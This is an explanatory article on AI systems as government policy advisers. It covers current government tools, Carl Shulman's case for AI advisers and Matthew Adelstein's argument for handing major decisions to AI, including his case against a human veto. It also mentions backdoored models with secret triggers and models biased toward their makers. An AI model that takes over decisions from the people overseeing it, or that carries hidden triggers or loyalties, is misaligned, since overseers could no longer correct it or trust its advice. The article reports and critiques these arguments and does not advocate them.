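# AI Systems as Policy Advisers: Whether They Could Recommend Political Solutions, and the Risks of Relying on Them

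## What AI policy advice is and where governments use it

AI policy advice is advice on public decisions that comes wholly or partly from an artificial intelligence system. Governments have used computer models of taxes, traffic and epidemics for decades, but each model handled one kind of question and needed a specialist to run it. Since the early 2020s, officials and ministers have been able to type a question about any policy in ordinary language and get a reasoned written answer within a minute. Several governments now use such systems to sort evidence or check draft laws, and in September 2026 the United Arab Emirates approved a set of them as advisers to its cabinet.

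Most of this relies on large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions and write in ordinary language. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers after each batch of predictions to make later ones slightly better. The developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, so someone has to decide what counts as a good answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users type questions and instructions to a language model. Newer versions also search the web, run calculations and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and the industry calls such systems "agentic". The model composes each answer afresh, so rewording a question can change the advice.

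The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* gives a standard definition of an AI system: a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Most of the political argument is about recommendations and decisions. A policy recommendation is advice to adopt one course of action, and it combines predictions of effects with a judgement of which effects matter most. Evidence can correct the predictions, but it cannot by itself settle whether shorter hospital waits are worth higher taxes. An AI adviser is an AI system whose output informs a political decision that a person formally makes. It may supply only the predictions, or the judgement as well.

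### Six roles, from collecting evidence to deciding

An AI system can play six roles in a political decision, ordered here roughly from least to most influential: collecting evidence, synthesising it, forecasting effects, listing options, recommending one option, and deciding. Suppose a city council has £10 million to spend on cutting homelessness and brings in an AI system (the figures that follow are invented).

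As evidence, the system gathers the shelters' nightly counts, court records of evictions, local rents, reports from other cities and letters from residents. Officials could do the same with more time. The system influences the council's decision through what it misses. People who sleep on friends' sofas don't appear in shelter counts, and if nobody looks for them elsewhere, the council will plan for fewer homeless people than there are.

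Evidence synthesis means combining all this material into one account of what is known. For example, the account might describe a few hundred people who have lived on the street for years, and a much larger number of households that lose their homes after an eviction and spend some weeks in a shelter. Even to write this, the system has to weigh a careful trial from a distant city against a weaker study from a nearby one, and choose how much of their disagreement to report to councillors, few of whom will read the original sources.

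Forecasting puts numbers on the likely results of possible actions. A forecast might predict that spending the £10 million on permanent flats with support staff would house 300 long-term rough sleepers, while spending it on emergency rent help would keep 900 households from losing their homes. Events could prove either prediction right or wrong, but the council will see only the results of the option it chooses.

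A list of options may matter more in practice than a forecast, even though it looks more modest, because a council seldom chooses something that nobody has put in front of it. If the list includes flats, rent help and extra shelter beds but leaves out a change to the planning rules that would let builders put up more cheap housing, the council is unlikely to adopt that change.

To recommend one option, the system has to compare housing 300 people with preventing 900 evictions. Let *w* be the number of prevented evictions that count as much as housing one long-term rough sleeper. The flats are then worth 300 × *w* and the rent help is worth 900, so the flats are better if *w* is above 3 and the rent help is better if it is below 3. The forecasts don't determine *w*. A councillor who thinks that years on the street are the worst thing a city can permit might set it at 10, while one who is thinking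 of the children in the 900 households might set it at 2. A system that recommends one option has in effect used some value of *w*, even if nobody supplied one and the answer doesn't mention it.

Deciding means that the system allocates the money itself, under authority from the council. Giving AI systems the authority to make major decisions is called a handoff. In the other five roles, a councillor still signs the decision, and voters can remove that councillor. This distinction weakens if the council approves every recommendation without reading it, because the system is then effectively making the decisions.

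### What governments use today

Most documented government use is near the low end of this scale. In the OECD's 2023 Digital Government Index, 70% of the countries covered had used AI to improve internal processes, and 33% to improve the design and implementation of policy. Those figures are dated, but the cases governments have made public since then show a similar pattern.

The best-documented example is Consult, a tool the UK government built to sort replies to public consultations. In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the regulation of the water industry in England and Wales, invited anyone to submit evidence between 27 February and 23 April. Its *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence* reports over 50,000 responses. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater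 government efficiency*, Consult grouped them into themes in around two hours for £240, and experts then needed 22 hours to check the results. If 22 hours is the total, that is about a second and a half per response, so the experts cannot have read them all. Staff did review stakeholders' submissions in detail by hand.

The department also compared Consult's sorting with that of two groups of human experts. In the headline result, the tool agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is biased towards the tool, which had two chances to find a match where each human group had one. The department's notes to editors give a better comparison using the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the tool's labels that a reviewer also gave with the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool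 found. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. On an earlier Scottish consultation with about 2,000 responses, the tool scored 0.76. The department was testing its own product, but the results are reasonable evidence that Consult sorts about as well as practised people do, on a task where they often differ.

People, rather than the software, made some of the choices that shaped the picture of public opinion. Two campaign groups, 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage, had run their own surveys. The Independent Water Commission's *interim summary of responses* explains that answers to these surveys went into the main analysis where the questions matched the official ones, which significantly raised the number of responses to certain questions. Answers to differently worded questions went into a separate analysis. Consult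 did only a narrow kind of synthesis, and the commission wrote the recommendations. The government nevertheless credits the tool with helping to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, and hopes that wider use will save 75,000 days of officials' work a year.

Parliaments have taken up similar tools, and *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Chris Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes several. The Italian Senate uses AI to cluster similar amendments, find overlaps and flag possible filibustering, so that staff can compare the substance faster than by hand. In Italy's lower house, a project called GENAI4LEX-B summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a programme called Ulysses to analyse and classify legislative material, and is adding an internal chatbot and making it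 easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, has tested using AI to write first drafts of the notes that explain a bill clause by clause, and warned about over-reliance and about who controls the data.

Nearly all of this work is clerical. The Italian filibuster flag is a partial exception, since calling a batch of amendments obstruction means judging the motives of the people who tabled them. Clerical work can still matter. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI error-finder that flagged a flaw in draft legislation on online casinos. The flaw was costing the state about €2 million a month in tax, and the prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider such tools. Stokel-Walker also reports worries that machine-written submissions could flood consultations and that officials may stop checking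 the themes a tool gives them.

The US federal government plans to go further by using Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for new regulations, as part of its drive to deregulate. The courts provide an outside check. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that a judge can strike down a rule as arbitrary if the agency skipped the required procedures.

In Ireland, individual government departments set their own limits on AI. Answers to parliamentary questions from the Labour politician Ged Nash, collected by The Irish Times, show a common rule that AI should not generate official documents, but the details vary considerably. The Department of Finance bars AI from producing memos for Government, replies to parliamentary questions and ministerial speeches, and allows it only as an aid. The Department of Transport forbids it for parliamentary replies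 but permits it for first drafts of some other official documents, which staff must then review, edit and approve. The Department of Health bars generative AI from official work unless there is an approved business case and a risk assessment. The Department of Agriculture does not permit AI for policy documents, speeches or press releases.

The Department of Enterprise has the most permissive rule. Its staff may use AI for research, initial drafts and "supporting decision making", but they must make their own value judgements and remain fully responsible for the output. AI may therefore help predict a policy's effects, while the official decides how much each effect matters. A busy official may struggle to keep these tasks separate, because an AI draft already contains some judgement about what matters. In their answers, the ministers described the rules but said much less about what staff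 do in practice.

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation is testing an AI system that forecasts the effects of government decisions and presents them in a table, 24tv.ua's *Майбутнє без помилок* ("A future without mistakes") reports. The table shows who would benefit from a decision, whether the state, a financial or industrial group, or a particular firm. It also rates the effects on citizens and businesses separately as positive, neutral or negative. The ministry hopes eventually to attach such a brief to every bill and cabinet decision, for the prime minister and the speaker of parliament to read before final approval. A person still makes the final decision, and the results are not yet fully reliable.

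The tool is appealing partly because it could expose hidden interests and corruption. Even a fallible table may help with this by showing readers where to look. A more ambitious idea is to have models propose versions of the state budget. 24tv.ua gives the example of a budget that delivers 2% growth, preserves military spending and raises soldiers' pay. People would set those aims, but if they specify only what to protect, the model chooses what to cut to fund them.

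The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious stated plans. In April 2026 it adopted a target of moving half of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, according to the state news agency WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* (2026). On 2 September the cabinet approved the launch of its planned "Cabinet AI Advisor". Its 32 specialised AI advisers analyse policies and legislation, assess their impact, review practice abroad and make recommendations, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026). The system also follows up on decisions and their implementation around the clock.

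The system's official role includes making recommendations, and its remit covers general policy. At the same meeting, the cabinet approved a companion system, which Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) says will issue decisions "within a governed framework" with support from agentic AI and the new adviser, so that work continues without interruption. It is unclear how much humans will do in that process. The principles that Khaleej Times lists for the adviser cover confidentiality and cybersecurity but do not specify who tests a recommendation before a minister acts on it. Emirati specialists interviewed for WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) expect the system to support ministers without replacing their judgement. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, added that its growing role needs clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability.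 It is too early to know how often ministers follow the advice or whether the advice is good.

Albania has the most famous case and, so far, one of the least consequential for policy. In September 2025 its government gave the rank of minister to Diella, a chatbot that the National Agency for Information Society had first built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). The stated aim was to rid public tenders of corruption, but today Diella helps people use e-Albania, the state's portal for online services. Users of version 4.0 describe what they need in ordinary words, and the system opens the right service and helps prepare the document. It handles about 20,000 interactions a day, according to a video message in Diella's voice reproduced in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

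The same message says that Diella will contribute to procurement reform. According to an undated government notice, MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement is the autumn of the following year. The German broadcaster DW found no evidence that the system has a real decision-making role. It also quoted a legal expert, Sokol Hazizaj, who argues that Albania's constitution ties the office of minister to a physical person and that existing law does not define who answers for an AI system's actions. The world's first "AI minister" therefore works as a help desk and does not yet fill any of the six roles on the scale.

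ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency behind Diella is under investigation for an alleged bid-rigging scheme. Prosecutors suspect its leaders of steering tenders to a criminal group. No court has convicted them, and Diella's development is not among the suspect contracts, according to *OCCRP*, an Albanian article on the findings of the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Still, a system that screens tenders depends on the people who supply its data and maintain it, so a corrupt agency could corrupt the screening.

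Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, now describes Diella in modest terms. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that it was not meant to transfer sovereignty from people to machines, and that no machine has democratic legitimacy, meaning an elected government's right to decide for others. In the version printed in Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said that every decision affecting the public must still have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer.

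### Ministers and their own chatbots

A minister's use of a chatbot on a phone is much harder to trace than an official system, which has a name, a budget and sometimes an evaluation. The minister may also be asking for the kind of recommendation that official tools avoid. The clearest record concerns Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, whose ChatGPT prompts *New Scientist* obtained through a freedom of information request. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes them as seven fairly simple questions. Kyle asked which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" means, and why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. An answer to the last question could easily shape policy. The government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious".

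Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with AI chatbots, particularly Claude. He said he enters loose thoughts, asks for structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats the process four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, requested his official prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both statements can be true only if thinking about his work as minister does not count as part of that work. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has said that he tried an AI tool on a pensions bill and found its output astonishing, down to the specific wording, but he did not name the tool.

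Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have not used chatbots for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, according to a freedom of information response that Tech.eu reported. A government spokesperson said that ministers make the final decisions. Both use AI outside work, Narayan for background research, though he has urged members of parliament to stop writing speeches with ChatGPT. The contrast with Kyle and Wildberger is therefore partly a matter of how the use is classified, since what ministers read in a chatbot's summary outside work can still influence their decisions in office.

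Small details in a prompt can change the policy advice a language model gives. AlgorithmWatch sent models requests like those officials might write and varied the context. In one test, the prompt asked which policy the evidence "most strongly supports" and named a politician from either the centre-left SPD or the centre-right CDU as the audience. Swapping the politician reversed the answer, even though the prompt asked repeatedly for an evidence-based one. The test was small and exploratory, and similar swaps elsewhere had no such effect. But it shows that a careful official who adds helpful context, as some government training recommends, can get a different reading of the evidence without noticing.

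The tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025 are the most dramatic alleged case of chatbot advice becoming policy. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced the tariff rates, and several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, though they warned that it was crude and risky. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove the link, and a person working in a hurry could have come up with the same formula. A record of what ministers and their staff asked chatbots, and what the chatbots answered, would settle such questions. Kyle's seven prompts are a rare example of such a record.

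Governments have quickly adopted AI to synthesize information and are experimenting with using it to forecast. The United Arab Emirates has given it a formal role in making recommendations. People disagree about how far this should go, and they take three positions. The first is that AI should advise, and even make recommendations, while people decide. The second is that AI should eventually take over major decisions. The third is that people must keep making political decisions, however capable AI becomes.

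## The case for AI advisers with people deciding

Some people want AI to advise politicians, who would still make the decisions. They argue that many policies fail because nobody worked out the likely effects in time, and that AI can make this analysis cheap. Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of how very capable AI would change society, set out an ambitious version of this argument in a 2024 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He expects AI to make the most difference to cognitive work, which is mainly what politicians, officials, scientists, journalists and voters do.

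Shulman thinks that if future AI systems forecast social and political events better than people do, they could change politics more than they change chemistry. In chemistry, a process eventually works or it doesn't, whatever its inventor hoped. Political evidence is rarely so decisive. If a fair reading of it gives a policy a 70% chance of success, supporters tend to talk as if the chance were 100% and opponents as if it were zero. An unbiased estimate would therefore be a big improvement even if it were not very accurate.

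### The COVID-19 example

Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he estimates did more than $10 trillion of damage. He describes what a trustworthy AI adviser would have recommended at each stage.

Before 2020, an AI adviser would have recommended spending far more on prevention. Researchers knew that the 1918 influenza had killed tens of millions of people, and two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had recently caused smaller outbreaks. Shulman bases his argument on expected losses. If a $10 trillion pandemic has a 1% chance of starting in any given year (a figure chosen here for easy arithmetic), the expected loss is $100 billion a year, and a programme that eliminated the risk would be worth that much. Shulman thinks spending on that scale, for instance on a global network to detect new diseases, would probably have prevented the pandemic. He gives no separate reason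 why a politician would have listened at this stage, and a strong one is hard to find because voters seldom reward politicians for preventing disasters.

After patients began arriving at hospitals in Wuhan, local officials may have played down the outbreak to protect their careers. An AI adviser to China's national leaders could have read the hospital reports and newspapers directly and forecast that the outbreak might cost trillions and damage the party's standing, which the leaders cared about. Another adviser, working for the local officials, would have recommended reporting the outbreak. The officials could have followed this advice safely, because it would have protected them from blame. The same systems could have shown which flights to stop and whether contact tracing was keeping up.

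In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed a faulty test and meanwhile kept others from using their own. The AI adviser would have recommended that the president overrule the agency. It would also have forecast how an epidemic that nobody could measure would hurt the president's chances of re-election.

The adviser would have recommended spending at least ten times as much on Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that paid for mass production of vaccines before trials had finished. European governments haggled over the price, and Shulman says they lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. Politicians hesitate to spend this way because a failed vaccine is embarrassing, and published advice would have helped them defend the decision.

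The last recommendation would have been challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Donald Trump would have listened because he wanted a vaccine before the November 2020 election, and the advice served his campaign. An adviser could have forecast that the normal timetable would miss that date and listed the likely delays, such as preparing a suitable strain of the virus or waiting for a commission that was not working over the weekend. It could also have named the official to replace or the rule to cancel.

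Shulman chose the mistakes with hindsight, whereas an adviser in January 2020 would have had only probabilities, and over the years it would also have warned of outbreaks that died out. Challenge trials also require a judgement about how much risk volunteers may take for other people's benefit, which forecasts can't settle. Still, at most of these stages some experts already held the view that Shulman now thinks correct. Politicians could not easily tell which experts those were, or had reasons to ignore them. So Shulman's case depends more on politicians acting on what AI finds than on AI discovering something new.

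### How public advice shifts blame

Shulman uses blame to explain why they would act. Suppose a minister must decide whether to buy a vaccine before its trials finish, thinks it has a 60% chance of working, and cares only about avoiding blame. Buying a useless vaccine would bring 10 units of blame, and failing to buy a good one would bring 2, because voters rarely notice deaths that an earlier purchase would have prevented. (All these numbers are invented.) The expected blame is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for buying and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for not buying, so the minister waits, although buying may be much better for the country.

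Now suppose a system the public trusts has openly recommended buying. If the minister buys and the vaccine fails, the minister can point to the advice, so the blame falls to, say, 3. If the minister refuses and the vaccine works, everyone knows the minister rejected the best available estimate, so the blame rises to 8. The expected blame is now 1.2 for buying and 4.8 for not buying, so the minister buys.

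Advice could plausibly change behaviour in this way without any new law, but the same pressure would also lead politicians to follow bad advice. If the minister has good private reasons to put the chance of success at only 30%, the expected blame is 2.1 for buying and 2.4 for refusing, so the minister still does as the system recommends. The more the public trusts the adviser, the harder it is for the politician to reject its advice. Shulman treats the pressure on politicians as a benefit, which it is if the advice is usually better than their own judgement.

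### Objections and replies

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, raised several objections that sceptics might make. One was that some social questions can't be answered without an experiment, however clever the adviser. Shulman replied that some people forecast such things better than others, so the answers cannot be pure guesswork, and that people understand disease and the economy far better than they did 200 years ago. This reply holds for questions that resemble past ones. It is weaker for large national policies that no country has tried, and Shulman conceded part of the point later in the interview. An AI system can learn from the separate lives of millions of workers, but the world economy has only one history, with few recessions in it. For an untried policy, the best advice may be to run a pilot, which an AI adviser can recommend, much as it would have recommended challenge trials.

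Wiblin also doubted that people would trust the advice, however good its record. Shulman answered that the trust of powerful people matters most, and that they could use systems their own allies had built or audited. A president who wanted to overrule the CDC would not have needed to convince the country first. AI could also do the work of expert staff a leader lacks, such as checking that agencies carry out an order. This is a sound defence of private advice, but it doesn't support the argument about blame, which requires voters to trust the adviser too.

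Surveys give only indirect evidence of how people would view an AI adviser with a known record. In a 2020 survey of more than 2,500 people in 11 countries, 51% of Europeans supported replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm, according to JRF's *Will AI replace policymakers*. In a 2026 YouGov poll, one in three people in the UK counted AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction, up from 15% a year earlier, according to The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026). People can hold both views, and neither poll covered such an adviser.

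The objection about power is harder to answer. Wiblin said that if Trump could ask an AI adviser how to speed up the vaccine, the Democrats could ask how to delay it until after the election. Shulman replied that many activists and voters would find such sabotage horrible, and that it helps a party only when voters blame the wrong side for the result. Voters with their own advisers could ask which party would leave them better off in four years. If even 5% of them based their vote on the answer, parties would have to take notice.

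This reply is the weakest because it assumes voters already have advisers they trust. The COVID-19 example also relies on a politician's interests happening to match everyone else's, since a fast vaccine would have helped both Trump and the public. If hiding an outbreak until after polling day would help a president win, an adviser tasked with winning would recommend hiding it. Shulman accepts that some people would use AI to entrench what they already believe, but expects the overall effect to be strongly positive.

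### Shulman's condition: users must be able to verify the advice

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the whole case may depend on whether different parties can trust that an AI system is honest. In his example, a legislator deciding how to regulate Google or OpenAI consults ChatGPT, which recommends a rule very favourable to OpenAI, its maker. The advice might be correct, but the legislator cannot tell by reading it, since a capable system could argue persuasively for a good rule or a bad one. A good record of advice on hospitals or housing helps only a little, because a system could be reliable on every subject except its maker's interests.

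Shulman's preferred remedy is for rival groups to check separately. Computer scientists on the left and on the right would each train a model to predict events accurately, then use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's internal workings, to find out what it represents as true. If the models agreed, a voter who understood none of the technical detail would still have a reason to believe the answer. Shulman compares this to geologists of different religions agreeing about the age of the dinosaurs. But agreement is weaker evidence if the models share a source of error, and most language models learn from largely the same internet text.

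He also suggests testing advisers against rules of good reasoning, such as the rule that an answer should stay the same when the parties who would gain from it change places. AlgorithmWatch ran a simple test of this kind when it swapped an SPD politician for a CDU politician, and the advice changed. Researchers could find out which rules work by training an AI system to deceive while obeying them, then keeping the rules that stop it from deceiving. A government with a weaker model could use that model to cross-examine a stronger one, since checking an argument is often easier than finding it.

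Shulman said these methods were not ready. A developer can train a model to behave normally until its input contains a secret phrase, and in 2024 nobody could reliably rule that out. Even the full source code and a record of every programmers' meeting might not be enough to show that a model had no such trigger. He thought voters and smaller countries would need help from people they already trust, including independent watchdogs that test the big companies' models for honesty.

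Zawya's *Two new AI-powered tools to support policymakers and practical AI adoption* (2026) reports that Apolitical, an online network for government employees, plans to release PolicyNova, an AI tool for researching policy options, with money from Google's philanthropic arm. An official who used it to research the regulation of AI companies would be in much the same position as Shulman's legislator, though there is no evidence that the tool favours Google. Apolitical promises to design the tool with governments, which would help if those governments also get to test it.

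### The practical case in 2025 and 2026

Other supporters want AI to do much less. Laura Gilbert, who founded the data science team and the AI incubator in 10 Downing Street, now leads work on AI for government at the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that the former prime minister set up, according to LSE's *Dr Laura Gilbert*. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) argues for new tools by describing how badly governments work without them. She recalls watching "four blokes from the same school" make policy overnight with pizza and beer, to be announced in the morning. She writes that in almost every failure, nobody had asked the questions that would have exposed the flaws, least of all to the people who had to deliver the policy.

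Her main example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of probation in England and Wales that began in 2014. The Ministry of Justice gave low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them by results, without running a pilot. Data on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute them to one company, so the ministry was paying for a result it could not properly measure. It had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22%. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

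An AI adviser could probably have spotted the flaw in the payment scheme, but probation staff objected at the time and the ministry went ahead anyway. As with COVID-19, somebody already had the right answer. An adviser would help more in the overnight meeting, when a minister has no time to consult anybody but can still question an AI. Gilbert's second example fits this better. In 2022 the ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", apparently without looking at 60 years of research on how labels affect people. That research is mixed, and Gilbert doesn't claim it settles the matter. She objects that nobody found it, weighed it and made an open judgement.

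Gilbert is enthusiastic about machines but also discusses their failures. *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026) summarises a talk in which she described experts' overconfidence in their own forecasts, as well as the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm, which led to street protests, and a passport photo checker that disproportionately rejected photos of darker-skinned women. She told the podcast AI Pioneers that her Downing Street incubator built trust by sharing its code, evaluations and failures. This partly meets Shulman's condition, but if a tool runs on a commercial model, this sharing doesn't open that model to inspection.

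Her employer has an interest in the outcome. *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir*, by Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva, reports that the institute is developing AI tools to help leaders make decisions and, according to insiders, plans to sell them to governments. The institute declined to comment. According to The National, the institute's September 2026 report recommends that governments simulate policies before adopting them and build AI into the centre of government, while leaving decisions to politicians. The recommendation may be sound, but following it would also create customers for such tools.

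John Hollywood, a scientist at the US research institute RAND, describes its small experiment in policy drafting in *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025). The prompt gives a language model the policy's objectives, resource limits, and descriptions of several invented stakeholders. The model drafts a policy, then critiques it and suggests changes from each stakeholder's point of view. It keeps the suggestions that improve the draft overall and repeats the process. The procedure imitates metaheuristics, algorithms that search for a good solution by making one small improvement after another.

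RAND used it to write a strategy for reducing violent crime. The draft was much more detailed, and closer to the evidence, than the one the model produced when simply asked for a strategy. This is a weak test, because RAND compared one AI draft with another and not with the work of experienced officials. The stakeholders' views were also the model's guesses, and real residents might object to something else. Hollywood calls the pilot very small and says its drafts are suited only to starting a discussion. RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) suggests another use, which is relevant to Gilbert's probation example: AI could monitor a policy continuously and suggest corrections when the figures go off track. Monitoring could not have made the reoffending data arrive sooner, but it might have found other signs of trouble.

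### Officials, citizens or both

Most of these proposals use AI to help officials. Gilbert wants it to help public servants do their jobs, and Beth Noveck of Harvard's Ash Center argues that every public servant should have AI support. Kanders (2026) reports in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* that Nesta, a British innovation charity, has piloted an evidence-finding tool called Policy Atlas with 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care. Officials are the obvious place to start, because they write the policies and can be trained to use the tools. Hollywood gives more weight to the public. He wants AI to digest large numbers of comments and revise drafts during public workshops, so that participants can shape the text instead of just reacting to it.

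Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, wants AI to serve both groups. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, a March 2026 essay from Free Systems, he compares AI with the printing press. Printing made information widely available, and AI makes it easy to find, analyse and understand. Hall uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see the facts and trade-offs more clearly and act on them. He does not expect the tools to resolve conflicts of values.

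Hall recommends trying AI in policymakers' real work and improving it as problems appear. One member of Congress told him that Claude was invaluable for outlining legislation. For citizens, he goes further and proposes AI delegates, systems that each act for one person in politics. A delegate could follow school board meetings, claim benefits, comment on proposed regulations, track what a representative does between elections and suggest how to vote. Hall also mentions delegates serving as policymakers alongside human supervisors, which comes close to handing decisions over to AI.

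Hall's own tests show how far off this is. In Japan, models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could read plenty of material from the party's website and very little from established newspapers. Several models can share this kind of error, so comparing their answers might not reveal it. When Hall had AI agents with different goals govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they got almost nothing done.

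He also extends Shulman's worry about the chatbot and its maker. Suppose a citizen tells a delegate to file a complaint against the company whose model it runs on. The company can change the model at any time, so the citizen cannot be sure whose instructions the delegate will follow. Hall wants companies to owe users something like a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of a trustee to act in the client's interest, with technical safeguards to detect violations. He discloses that he earns income from consulting for clients including Meta, which makes such models.

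Shulman begins with leaders, because they can act on advice at once, but his argument depends on citizens having advisers too. If only the government has one, voters cannot tell whether a minister ignored good advice or whether the advice was about winning the next election. In *Knowledge Twins*, Mulgan (2026) proposes that governments make decisions using shared models of cause and effect in areas such as mental health or economic growth. He also thinks citizens should be able to examine the reasoning behind a politician's promises. Publishing the advice and its assumptions would be a cheaper first step than giving every voter a delegate, and journalists and opposition parties could start checking it immediately.

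## The case for handing major decisions to AI

Supporters of AI advisers would leave the final decision with people. Those who favor handing major decisions to AI think this would waste much of the benefit, because politicians and voters would ignore the most important advice.

Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger, made the fullest recent case for handing major decisions to AI in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, which he wrote as Bentham's Bulldog (2026). He was then a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. He argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He leaves the timing open and doesn't think current systems are ready.

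### Adelstein's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems could become better than people at making decisions, because they could be more virtuous, more competent and faster.
2. Rapid technological change will force governments to make many decisions that are both very hard and very urgent.
3. The quality of a decision matters more than who makes it.
4. People who only receive advice from AI would reject much of it, including the advice that would correct their worst moral mistakes.

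Adelstein thinks AI could be more virtuous than people because developers can aim directly at honesty and compassion, whereas evolution shaped human character without a moral aim. He finds today's models friendlier and more reflective than people, and suspects he would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job. He expects superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to bring problems that people can't handle alone. For example, small groups might gain the power to threaten civilisations, and some threats might develop faster than anyone could respond.

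Speed alone justifies giving AI much less authority than a handoff of major decisions would. For example, a government could authorise a system to block a fast-moving cyberattack under rules that people had debated beforehand, and officials could review its actions the next day. The case for a handoff therefore relies more on the AI's virtue and competence.

For the third premise, Adelstein points out that few people object to denying children the vote. He also compares a handoff to electing representatives to decide for us. Voters can remove their representatives, though. He partly accepts this point, since he wants an early handoff to include a legal way for people to take power back. He admits that the value of democratic participation is controversial, but thinks the stakes outweigh it. He argues that nearly all future minds may be digital and that human voters might ignore their suffering.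 He would accept AI rule if it protected billions of digital minds for every person who lost political power. Someone who regards self-government as a right may reject that trade no matter how many minds it protects.

Adelstein and Shulman disagree about the fourth premise. Shulman expects public advice to put pressure on politicians, but Adelstein expects people to ignore advice that is morally demanding, just as people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely change their diet. If a superintelligent AI announced that the suffering of wild animals was a huge moral problem, he thinks most people wouldn't care much. He compares giving humans a veto over such a system to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

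A hypothetical example shows when this comparison holds. Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, 95 good and 5 bad, and a president vetoes 20% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. The veto blocks 19 good recommendations and 3 bad ones. If a bad decision does as much harm as a good one does good, the country is better off without the veto. If a bad decision does ten times as much harm, the veto prevents 30 units of harm and loses 19 units of benefit, so it is worth keeping. Some government mistakes cannot be undone, whereas a blunder in chess loses only one game. The case against a veto therefore depends on how bad the system's rare mistakes would be as well as on how often it is right.

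### The six conditions

Adelstein sets six conditions that AI systems should meet before people hand over most critical decisions. He suggests ways to check alignment, philosophical aptitude and testing. (The checks for the other three are illustrations.)

| Condition | What it requires | How people might check it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the system has no hidden motives | Watch how it behaves in important situations where it could misbehave; use interpretability techniques to examine its motives |
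| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and a willingness to reach views that people don't hold | Ask professional philosophers whether it outperforms the best of them; design benchmarks for philosophy |
| No lock-in | A willingness to keep revising its values | Present strong new arguments against its values; offer it a chance to make them permanent |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Ask the same question in many wordings over many months |
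| Intelligence | Enough ability for each decision it takes over, and immense superiority to people before it takes over most of them | Compare its forecasts and plans with those of the best experts, one field at a time |
| Testing | A record of good low-stakes decisions, then a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI | Let it run a company, and compare the results with those of similar companies |

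AlgorithmWatch's test with swapped politicians suggests that current models would have trouble with the coherence check. The company test is more practical, but it would reveal little about moral judgement, because companies, unlike governments, have a fairly clear measure of success.

The conditions on alignment and lock-in are in tension. An alignment test shows what values a system has now, but Adelstein wants the system to change its values when it meets a good enough argument. People would therefore be giving power to a system whose future values nobody had tested. Adelstein expects a system that reasons well to change its values mostly for the better, so the outcome depends heavily on the system's philosophical aptitude.

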